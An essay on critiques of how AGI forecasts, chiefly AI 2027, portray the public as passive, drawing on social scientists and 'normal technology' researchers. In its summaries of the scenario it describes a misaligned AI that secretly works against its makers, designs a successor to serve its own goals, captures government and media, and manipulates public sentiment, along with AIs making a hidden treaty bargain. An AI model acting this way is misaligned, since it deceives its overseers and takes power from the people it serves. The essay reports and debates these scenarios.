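# Critiques of the Passive Public in AGI Scenario Forecasting

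## How AGI scenarios portray the public

An AGI scenario is a forecast, written as a dated story, of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and how people and governments would respond. AGI has no agreed definition, but scenario writers usually mean an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The most widely read scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds a superintelligence, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a small committee keeps control of it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the work's 2026 sequel to listeners, said millions of people had read the original, and Axios' *First look*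 (2026) names Vice President JD Vance as one of them.

Social scientists, activists, and researchers who see AI as a "normal technology" have all objected to how AGI scenarios portray the public. They say that in these scenarios company leaders, officials and AI systems make the decisions, while everyone else protests, worries or adapts. A passive public, in this sense, is one that holds opinions and reacts to events without changing the decisions that determine the outcome. People who march against the technology and tell pollsters they detest it still count as passive if those in charge would have made the same decisions anyway.

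### One path, told by date

Some scenario exercises describe several possible futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers several built around "critical uncertainties", including whether the public will trust AI. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", a long slump in progress and investment, to an intelligence explosion. They cover effects on the social contract and human agency as well as growth and security. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead asked what would happen next, wrote down one answer, and repeated the question until October 2027, where their story forks.

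*AI 2027* describes a path close to the one its forecasters considered most likely, but even the most likely path can be improbable. If a forecaster gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and no more than a 10 percent chance of arriving in any other year, then 2027 is the most likely year (the mode), yet the forecaster thinks there is an 85 percent chance that AGI will not arrive that year. Those numbers are invented, but a footnote in *AI 2027* shows a similar gap. Its forecasters' medians, the years by which each of them gave AGI even odds, ranged from 2028 to 2035. More recently, they have moved back to 2027. The AI Futures Project titled its November 10, 2026 forecast update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

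An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. *AI 2027* measures this with a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic research. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so OpenBrain makes a week and a half of progress each week. It reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when a year of progress takes a week.

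Most of this happens out of public view, through internal deployment, which is a company's use of an AI system for its own work before, or without, releasing it to customers. In January 2027, OpenBrain withholds its new model, Agent-2, and uses it for research. Agent-3 follows in March. The first public release from this line comes in July, and it is only Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. By September, OpenBrain is running Agent-4, which the public has never heard of. Even an agreement to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment is worthless, because OpenBrain counts only outside release as deployment.

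A footnote in *AI 2027* lists who knows Agent-2's full capabilities: 200 people at OpenBrain, 140 of them from the team that makes the models more capable, and 50 government officials. Several people in this group are spies, and China learns a great deal from them. The officials all work for the executive branch, in the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the federal cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute, and the list includes nobody from Congress.

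### Anger without consequences, 2025 to August 2027

Ordinary people first appear as customers. In 2025 they see advertisements for AI assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but few use them. By late 2026 AI has begun to take jobs, the market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", and many workers expect to lose theirs next. The public's first political act comes at this point, when 10,000 people protest in Washington, and it gets half a sentence. Nobody in the story responds to the protest, and the next paragraph is about the Department of Defense expanding its contracts with OpenBrain.

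In AI 2027, officials begin to take AI seriously in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows them Agent-2 and they see how well it hacks. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. One official raises the possibility of nationalizing the company, but the President defers to his advisors, who are tech industry leaders, and only adds security requirements to a contract.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tries to keep the White House friendly because, by this point, hardly anyone outside the executive branch could still halt its work. A footnote describes Congress and the courts as too "slow, too divided and/or deferential to the President" and too "out of the loop". The scenario includes almost nothing else about the courts, and no judge issues a ruling in either ending. Labor unions play no part in the scenario.

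In May most people, including most academics, politicians and journalists, still underestimate how fast AI is moving. The first figures on public opinion come in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. The company has 25 percent approval and 60 percent disapproval, with 15 percent unsure. People regard AI as a Big Tech plot against their jobs. But a tenth of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI "a close friend", so hostility toward OpenBrain coexists with considerable attachment to its products and those of its rivals. The push for immediate regulation that month comes from the trailing AI companies, which want to slow OpenBrain down. It fails because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

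By August in *AI 2027*, the White House understands that AI is "deeply unpopular with the public", but believes that America will lose to China if it stops. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market. *AI 2027* continues, "Then they focus entirely on winning the arms race". This is the scenario's clearest line about the public's role. The administration accepts AI's unpopularity and doesn't change its policy toward OpenBrain.

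### The leak

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and that it is quietly working against them. In October, a whistleblower passes their memo to the *New York Times*. The article causes a "massive backlash", amplified by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress rejects the industry's argument that America is in an arms race it has to win. It subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. Twenty percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

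Foreign governments are also furious. The US had placated its allies with glimpses of obsolete models, and European leaders now accuse it of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The story includes a lot of politics, despite its reputation for leaving politics out. The public is angry about jobs as well as a rogue AI. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only 1 percent in a year and remains within its historic range. Economists in the story still disagree about how AI is affecting work.

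The administration responds by tightening its control over OpenBrain. It amends an existing contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and tells the public that the company was out of control but that oversight is now in place. Public anger contributes to this decision, but officials were already getting nervous before the memo came out, and they also worried about how powerful OpenBrain had become. The scenario does not mention the subpoenas again.

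Protests do change one decision, but the workers with that leverage are OpenBrain's own. In October 2027, the White House considers replacing the company's CEO with someone it trusts, then gives up the idea after "intense employee protests".

The committee then hears the case for halting all internal use of Agent-4. The worried researchers warn of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is two months behind. In the scenario's account of the debate, neither side mentions voters, Congress or the summits in Europe. The committee's ten members then vote, and the scenario splits into two endings depending on the result.

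### The race ending

The clearest conflict between public opinion and government policy in *AI 2027* comes after the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In November, China, which fears both American power and its own AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. "The American public mostly supports going to the bargaining table", but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning. He nods, and the government does not pursue the treaty.

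Opposition then fades, largely because life gets better. Agent-4 has secretly designed its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own ends. Agent-5 becomes the trusted advisor of senior officials, and those who warn that it is gathering power sound like conspiracy theorists. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as a holiday season of great optimism, and as probably the last month in which humans could still have kept control of their future. By mid-2028 people are losing their jobs, but AI systems in government manage the change so well that these workers are "happy to be replaced". By 2029 most people either go through the motions of working or live on a luxurious basic income, and those who are unhappy can "post angry screeds into the void".

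In early 2030 of the scenario, the AI's factories spread onto land where people live. This would once have provoked resistance, but by then the AI has captured both government and media, and it gets permission easily.

In the scenario, the public is angry in 2027 but content by 2028. A superintelligence produces this contentment with money, good administration and control of the institutions through which people might have objected, so it is not a claim about human nature. If the portrayal has a weak point, it is in the earlier months, when people are still hostile, Congress is still independent and the AI does not yet run the government.

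### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending begins in the same October, with the same leak, subpoenas and summits, but this time the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. *AI 2027* gives "immense public pressure" as the first reason for the vote and the members' own fears of misalignment as the second. This counts against the claim that the public has no influence at all in the scenario.

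The pressure continues to have effects for some months. Assurances from the President and the CEO fail to calm the public. Some people want to shut AI off entirely, some want to race faster, and others want the government to save them. But the general mood turns against AI, and Congress passes a few Covid-style relief payments for displaced workers. In March 2028, as the Vice President goes into the Super Tuesday primaries, OpenBrain's net approval is around −20. AI is the first thing on voters' minds, and "mostly they want it to stop." All the candidates promise a safety net and tough treatment of OpenBrain's leaders. The Oversight Committee could give one candidate the best campaign advisor in the world, but it gives both major parties equal access. It does this partly out of idealism, and partly because it fears whistleblowers and expects that Congress, the public and the courts would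 object to a committee choosing the next president.

These pressures constrain the people in charge but do not control them. In March voters want AI to stop, but superintelligence arrives in April. In May a smaller version is released to the public "with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI", and a footnote adds that nobody tells the public about the instructions. The courts also miss a chance to intervene. Earlier, in November 2027, the President used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five main American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The move is legally possible partly because the leaders of those companies agree not to sue in return for seats in the new structure.

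Public opinion also helps bring about a treaty with China in July 2028, which both countries celebrate. An American and a Chinese AI negotiate the treaty, but its public text is a decoy for a separate bargain between them over who gets the resources of space. The White House knows about this bargain, but the Chinese leadership does not.

At town halls that September, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. When his opponent says Congress should have control, he answers that Congress would be too slow, and the public is "mostly mollified". Although he was trailing badly in March, he wins easily in November.

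Foreign populations play a smaller role than American voters in both endings. Foreign governments spy, protest and bargain, but the people they govern rarely appear. In February 2028, the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" as they come to matter less. Later, developing countries escape poverty through basic income and foreign aid that other people decide to provide. The exception is China, where pro-democracy protests around 2030 grow into a bloodless coup and then elections. But the uprising succeeds because American and Chinese superintelligences had planned it for years and China's own AI systems sabotage the attempt to suppress it.

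Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which is a little harsher on the slowdown ending than the text is. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider who would rule after 2030 and find two outcomes plausible. The committee might seize power for good, or a member who favors democracy might alert the press or Congress. Congress might then demand a share of control, and power might spread further, perhaps all the way back to the public. This second outcome depends on a split inside the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Congress "couldn't do much" if all the AIs were on one side.

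### Before and after *AI 2027*

Ordinary people had even less to do in the genre's best-known earlier example, *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated AI research could bring superintelligence soon afterward. He expected the US government to respond by taking over the work, in a project he compared to the building of the atomic bomb. In his account, a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, see what is coming first, and national security officials realize it later. The essay is mostly about power plants, chips, spies and rivalry with China, and elections and protest have almost no part in it. *AI 2027* gave mass politics a larger role, with poll numbers, subpoenas and a presidential campaign.

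The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, from July 2026, goes a little further in that direction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI is a live issue in the 2028 election, where both presidential candidates "keep getting asked what they'll do about AI" and try out more and more dramatic proposals. A reader who quoted that line in a comment on the announcement wanted much more about these election politics. The reader argued that with AI companies so disliked, some candidate would surely go further than the others by promising a government takeover of the companies, and the scenario had no such branch.

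*AI 2040* is poor evidence of what its writers expect from the public, because they offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, calls it a wish list. On the Lawfare podcast, host Kevin Frazier described it as an example of what the team calls "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy proposal by working out in detail how it might go in practice. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right thing even to an audience that would probably not listen. *AI 2027* remains the fuller source for the team's published expectations about how people would behave.

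### Reaction and decision

In AI 2027, the public opposes OpenBrain but does not decide the outcome. It disapproves of the company by more than two to one, a fifth of it considers AI the country's most important problem, and most of it wants to negotiate with China. The best evidence that the public isn't decisive is that the same backlash precedes both endings. The vote is 6–4 to race in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two people changing their minds. The slowdown ending allows that public pressure can help to persuade those two. The race ending was written first, based on what its writers considered most plausible. In it, the pressure is not enough to persuade them, and the public has no other means of stopping the company. The writers and their critics disagree about whether a public that angry would really have no other means.

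## The objection from social science

A forecaster who estimates how capable AI will be each month, and then asks how people will respond, assumes that technology moves first and society reacts. Social scientists who criticize AGI scenarios dispute this. They argue that conflicts over work, money and authority, fought out in markets, agencies and elections, help determine what companies build, who may use it, how fast it spreads and who pays for the damage. If they are right, a forecast that treats politics as background leaves out a main cause, and could be wrong about what happens even if it predicts every advance in AI correctly.

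Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, has directed this argument at *AI 2027* by name. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) traces the scenario back to the Singularity, the idea, set out by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in a 1993 essay, that machines able to improve themselves will suddenly overturn all the old rules of human life. Farrell prefers a variation by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that the Singularity had already happened, as the Industrial Revolution. It brought unpredictable, runaway technical growth and disoriented the people who lived through it. Shalizi thought it was over by 1918, but Farrell thinks it is still going on, with electricity, computers and AI as successive stages.

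Farrell uses this history to explain the pace of adoption. Researchers who see AI as a normal technology point out that organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. Farrell adds that adoption is slow because it requires social and economic changes, and people struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. On this account, the pace depends partly on politics, so a forecaster cannot predict it from the technology alone.

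### Farmers, elevators and grades

Farrell and Shalizi developed the argument together in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in May 2026. They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganizing relations among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples.

Farrell and Shalizi start from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also worked on economics and public administration. Simon observed that people can process only a little information in a complicated world, so they build institutions that do some of the processing for them. A price sums up what a buyer needs to know about how a product was made. A census turns a population into categories, and an opinion poll turns millions of views into a few percentages. Farrell and Shalizi call these simplifications "coarse-grainings". They are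 lossy, like a heavily compressed photograph, because they keep some features and discard the rest. A large language model is another coarse-graining, of an enormous body of text.

No large society could work without such simplifications, but the choice of what to leave out helps some people and hurts others. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. A national grain market needed standard grades so that buyers could trust a shipment without inspecting it. The grades were crude, and grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, learned to exploit them. Farmers got the lower price for wheat just below a grade's cutoff and nothing extra for wheat well above it. The elevator owners could mix the two, adding just enough good wheat to lift the whole batch into the higher grade, and keep the difference in price.

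Farmers believed they were being robbed, and there was considerable unrest. But they had trouble organizing against a system that looked technical and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect something similar with AI. People may know that an automated system is hurting them well before they can say how, and the resulting conflicts may be more frequent and stranger than the old ones.

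The example shows why they regard institutions as causes. The grading system made a national market possible and moved money from farmers to elevator owners. A forecast of how railroads and grain elevators would change the Midwest would have missed both effects if it had covered only the machinery.

The idea also fits how *AI 2027* portrays voters, though Farrell and Shalizi do not apply it there. The scenario describes the public largely through approval ratings and poll results. These show which way opinion leans but leave out the parties, churches, unions and neighborhood groups through which people act on it, so the public is bound to look passive. For example, the scenario mentions a protest march but gives almost no detail about who organized it.

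### Government from the top down

*AI as Social Technology* is mostly about bureaucracy, and it mainly criticizes writers who think AI will finally make governments do as they are told. One paper it criticizes, by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, suggests that a single vast AGI system might carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks, but also warns of a loss of liberty. It also criticizes Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. In these accounts, the trouble with bureaucracy is that orders get garbled on the way down.

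Simon's studies of government suggest a different problem. Agencies usually have conflicting goals and no common unit for comparing them. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Ben Recht, who says "you can't optimize a trade-off." A computer can find the best way to reach a specified goal, but someone must still decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

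The political scientist Charles Lindblom similarly argued that much coordination happens as officials adjust to their superiors, subordinates and peers, although orders from the center are more visible. Lower-level staff know things about local circumstances that their superiors do not, so a perfectly obedient bureaucracy could produce worse results than a disobedient one.

Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will let rulers see everything that happens below them. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have manipulated those figures in response. If leaders switch to reports written by language models, officials can try to influence the documents that the models read. Bad simplifications can do terrible harm. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures,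 and more than 30 million people starved.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument is a serious challenge to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems manage mass job losses so well that the workers are content. If the argument is right, skill alone can't achieve this, because people disagree about what managing job losses well would mean. They may disagree, for example, about whether a displaced accountant should get an income, a new job, a share of the company or a veto. The best defense of the scenario is that its superintelligence can make people comfortable enough to stop objecting without finding the right answer, and it has an enormous and fast-growing economy to do it with.

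Farrell and Shalizi say their argument covers any plausible AGI descended from current technology. But some of their evidence is about the weaknesses of current models, such as poor performance on rare or novel cases, and will become weaker if the models improve. Their point about conflicting goals doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

They also think speculation about AGI does harm now. They call it a genre "more liable to confuse smart people and lead them astray" than to guide public action. Their example is DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of expert staff would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

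Farrell and Shalizi accept that the cuts had many other causes, and one remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence about the influence of a whole genre. It is even weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, which warns at length about what happens when officials hand their judgment over to AI. Farrell and Shalizi mention the scenario only briefly, in saying they want to move debate away from whether AI will transform the human condition. They also say they are not trying to predict the future or run a fair test between their approach and AGI forecasts. They make a good case that the forecasts omit a cause, but they do not estimate how much including it would change them.

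### Who writes the social contract

In *AI 2027*, displaced workers receive help from those in power rather than winning it through a strike or a mass movement. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall (2026) gives reasons to doubt that people would accept such an arrangement. He is responding to AI companies and does not mention *AI 2027*, so applying his argument to the scenario is an extrapolation.

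Hall begins with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Hall is not convinced that this will happen, but asks what politics would look like if it did. Unlike in an ordinary recession, when output falls along with employment, the economy would boom while people lost their jobs, and a small elite would become extremely rich. Voters would be furious at being shut out, and Hall thinks they "may well stop the boom from arriving at all".

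OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preempt this anger. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and an assistance program for workers who lose jobs to automation. Hall considers the work serious but says it can't settle anything yet.

Hall's main reason is historical. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, the populist senator Huey Long and the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions. Britain's postwar welfare state followed wartime mobilization and mass labor organization. In Hall's account, the people affected by an upheaval force the powerful to agree to a social contract. An offer from the companies is more like a settlement proposed before negotiations have begun, by the party with the most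 to lose. Hall expects that by the time the public organizes, it will want more than the companies have offered, including bans on AI in some sectors, a say for workers over automation, and much higher taxes.

He would prefer the companies to publish data on how AI is affecting jobs, and to make commitments that take effect automatically if unemployment passes a certain level. Those affected could bargain with good information when the time came.

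Hall's argument depends on the public having power, which it could lose in an AGI scenario. Hall relies on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that lasting, inclusive institutions come from bargaining among groups with real power. The sit-down strikers had power because factories needed them, whereas workers whom AI has already replaced can't stop production by staying home. They can still vote, which is the kind of power Hall mostly has in mind, but in the race ending of *AI 2027* the AI soon controls the government as well. Hall's case is therefore strongest for the period before the AI takes over, when the scenario's voters are angry and Congress might still listen to them.

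In *AIPolitics 15*, Saunders (2026) replied to Hall, agreeing that the companies could not write the contract themselves but questioning whether better measurement would help the public. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models since 2024 and had published none of its findings. Its results went to Commerce Department officials, while other information went to military procurement staff and private investors. No body representing displaced workers was among the recipients. Congress similarly lacks information about Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. In this respect the scenario's treatment of institutions is quite serious, since the public is weak partly because of who receives information.

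### Silver's warning to Silicon Valley

Nate Silver, the election forecaster, thinks the technology industry has underestimated the political effects of its own work. He has argued in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin, that those effects will be profound and unpredictable, although one reader complained that he had not said what they would be. In August 2026 he discussed the subject with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who had just spent ten days talking to opponents of data centers in Wisconsin and Michigan. In their conversation, *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026), Silver said that AI had probably passed an inflection point in American politics.

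Silver thinks the public is hostile to AI because the industry's message was never going to appeal to a wider audience. The industry told people that AI would take white-collar jobs and that this was good, and that AI might destroy the world but the potential benefits were worth it. Silver considers the hostility an actual problem rather than a public relations problem, as AI companies describe it, because people have good reason to ask whether a project their town negotiated in secret will benefit them. Some of their specific complaints may be wrong (Sun thinks worries about water are overblown), but anxieties that look irrational often have a rational basis.

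Sun's interviews also support Farrell and Shalizi's claim that existing institutions shape how people respond to a technology. Sun had expected anger about AI and jobs, but heard much more about mayors and councils that had signed nondisclosure agreements and "sold out" to large companies. People rarely mentioned AI unless Sun asked. A forecast of public opinion based only on what AI can do would not have predicted these complaints about local officials.

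Silver's warning is aimed at Silicon Valley, and applying it to *AI 2027* is a further step. He discussed the scenario itself on a 2025 podcast with the psychologist Maria Konnikova, but his main criticism there concerned whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver pointed out that good poker players can resist manipulation. The *AI 2027* team replied that its overall forecast would stay the same even if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation. The exchange did not address the political argument.

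Hall and Silver disagree about how far the politics of AI had developed by 2026. In May, Hall wrote that there was anxiety but no backlash yet, defining backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies. He thought the opposition to data centers might be mostly ordinary resistance to large building projects. Saunders answered that a cultural and political backlash had already arrived, although a backlash driven by job losses had not. The November midterms favored Silver and Saunders, because voters made punitive demands before there was mass unemployment. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 ballot measures on data centers, and all but one ended in a halt, a moratorium or a ban.

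### Decades or a single year

The historical cases show that politics can redirect a technology over a long period. They give much less reason to think it can do so in a year, roughly the length of the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*. Farrell's Singularity has taken two centuries. Hall says political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century, through labor movements, socialist parties and several revolutions. The Chicago farmers knew they were losing money and still struggled to mount a challenge. An AI system in internal deployment would be harder to organize against than a grain elevator, because most people would not know it existed.

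Some of Hall's evidence supports the scenario's timing. He predicts a true populist backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He calls the figure arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point loss would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. Unemployment in *AI 2027* has risen by less than two points when the committee votes on Agent-4, so by Hall's rule the backlash would not yet have started, though the scenario's public is already angrier than it would be under that rule.

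Hall also describes the American political system as reactive, and says that no major economic policy of the modern era was in place before the disruption it addressed. A reactive system may be good enough for a change that unfolds over 30 years, but it may respond to a one-year change after the important decisions have been made. Hall recognizes this problem, and thinks researchers have perhaps a couple of years to prepare, or less if AI does start to improve itself.

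The data center votes are better evidence that politics can move quickly. But Sun reports that a data center takes two to six years to build, so most of the computing power for an intelligence explosion in 2027 would come from sites that were finished or well under way before voters rejected new ones. The votes could have an effect sooner if they frightened investors. Anton Leicht made a similar argument in 2025, predicting that a societal backlash would help slow AI down and that companies would need successful public products to keep their funding. The *AI 2027* team agreed that such effects were "real and important", but answered that the explosion would take only about a year, mostly out of public view, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long.

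The team came closer to the social scientists' main point when it responded to an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all delay AI. It said that if each shock had a 30 percent chance of happening, it would leave each one out of its story, even though at least one would probably happen. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66 percent. This is a fair defense of describing the most likely path, but it treats public unrest as an outside shock, like a war over Taiwan. Farrell and Shalizi see conflict as part of how a technology develops. On their view, the chance of unrest should rise as AI takes jobs and frightens officials, so a forecaster can't treat it as fixed. Both this exchange and the one with Leicht date from spring 2025, before Farrell, Hall and Silver published the arguments described here.

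Even if political intervention becomes more likely as AI advances, it may not favor the public. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek control over their regulators. Institutions such as the Oversight Committee matter in *AI 2027* too, but a few people control them. To show that the scenario's public is too passive, a critic has to identify an institution that ordinary people can use and that works fast enough.

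One way around the time limit is to act before 2027. A company that starts an intelligence explosion that year will use chips, power supplies and contracts it acquired in 2025 and 2026, and will be bound by legal obligations it took on then. Towns, legislatures and courts could change all of these in those years, while the company still needed their permission to build.

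## The objection from those who see AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most of AI's benefits and dangers arise after a system is built, as people adopt it, and that society has the most control over both at this stage. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, about two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two as rivals.

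Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to have comparable effects, though over decades. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. They also recommend treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

### Four stages between a breakthrough and its effects

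Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that forecasters often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use through society, which for a disruptive technology may require firms to reorganize and laws and social norms to change. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated the sequence with programming: a language model, then an AI code editor, then people making simple apps for themselves, and finally "extreme personalization".

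The later stages are slow because they depend on people. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organizing workers.

Adoption takes even longer in high-stakes work, because mistakes can do serious harm and often show up only in use. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a sign that the doctor already suspected it.

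Even a popular product can have limited effects at first. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

### Who gives AI its power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence expect systems to gain more power as they become more capable, until humans lose control. They doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on making sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep rising, but think society can stop capability from turning into dangerous power.

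Those who see AI as a normal technology argue that a system gets power when people deploy it, and that people usually extend their trust a little at a time. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with a consequential decision.

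Many people have a say in how AI is adopted. Customers can refuse a product that makes too many errors. Regulators can withdraw a license, as they did with Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause. Workers hold much of an organization's unwritten knowledge, which an AI system would need to replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. Insurers probably have a say too, since a hospital may be unable to use a tool that its insurer refuses to cover, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't mention them in this role.

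Public opposition has held back a powerful technology at this stage before. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. The plants' safety risks were local, and in many countries they provoked a backlash that severely limited the industry.

If AI can gain much power only with the cooperation of workers, customers and voters, the public can't be passive. The public in *AI 2027* can be passive because OpenBrain's AI gets better at AI research inside the company, which is its only important customer. By the time outsiders have to decide whether to trust its most capable versions, the AI is better than they are at politics and at hiding its aims. The public's passivity follows from the assumption that an AI can become superhuman in a laboratory and acquire power quickly afterward, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not need a low opinion of the public to reach this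 result.

Having a say at each stage doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media, where the harms were hard to trace to particular products, market forces did not fix them and regulators were slow to act. The journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic argument but worries more about the risks, notes that normal technologies such as meatpacking and coal mining went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up. Society could survive that period and learn from it, but *AI 2027* warns that there may be no second attempt with superintelligence.

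### Why they don't write scenarios

The AI Futures Project has often pressed Narayanan and Kapoor for a scenario of their own. In a September 2025 guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reported telling the project's members, when asked, that 2027 would look much like 2025. The members then asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw the lack of a concrete answer as a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this kind of forecasting makes sense only to someone who already shares the project's view of how technology changes society. They think human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

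They also pointed to Kokotajlo's record. His 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, made him well known among AI safety researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction. Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects in a podcast discussion with one of them.

This is only one forecast, but *AI 2027*'s lead author wrote it, and it was weakest on the subject that critics of the passive public care about. Readers therefore have reason to trust the scenario's account of voters less than its account of AI research, but no reason to expect voters to be more effective than the scenario suggests. A forecaster who can't predict how people will respond might overestimate their influence as easily as underestimate it.

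### Fast adoption without permission

Scott Alexander answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in the summer of 2025. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals buying sepsis tools, but that the most aggressive users would set the pace. Shortly before he wrote, Elon Musk's company xAI had updated its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent fantasies for hours. xAI took Grok offline briefly and then restored it, and people continued to ask it for facts.

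Alexander's main evidence is how quickly professionals adopted chatbots. One study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62 percent used AI to help write code. Among government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. Alexander, a doctor, said that he and many of his colleagues typed treatment plans into a chatbot and asked whether they had missed anything.

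Much of this use had bypassed institutions. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor with a phone doesn't have to ask anyone. If Alexander is right, the public does take an active part in the spread of AI, but as millions of separate users whose choices speed it up. Hospital boards, unions and regulators, which might have decided collectively whether to use AI, learn about its use afterward.

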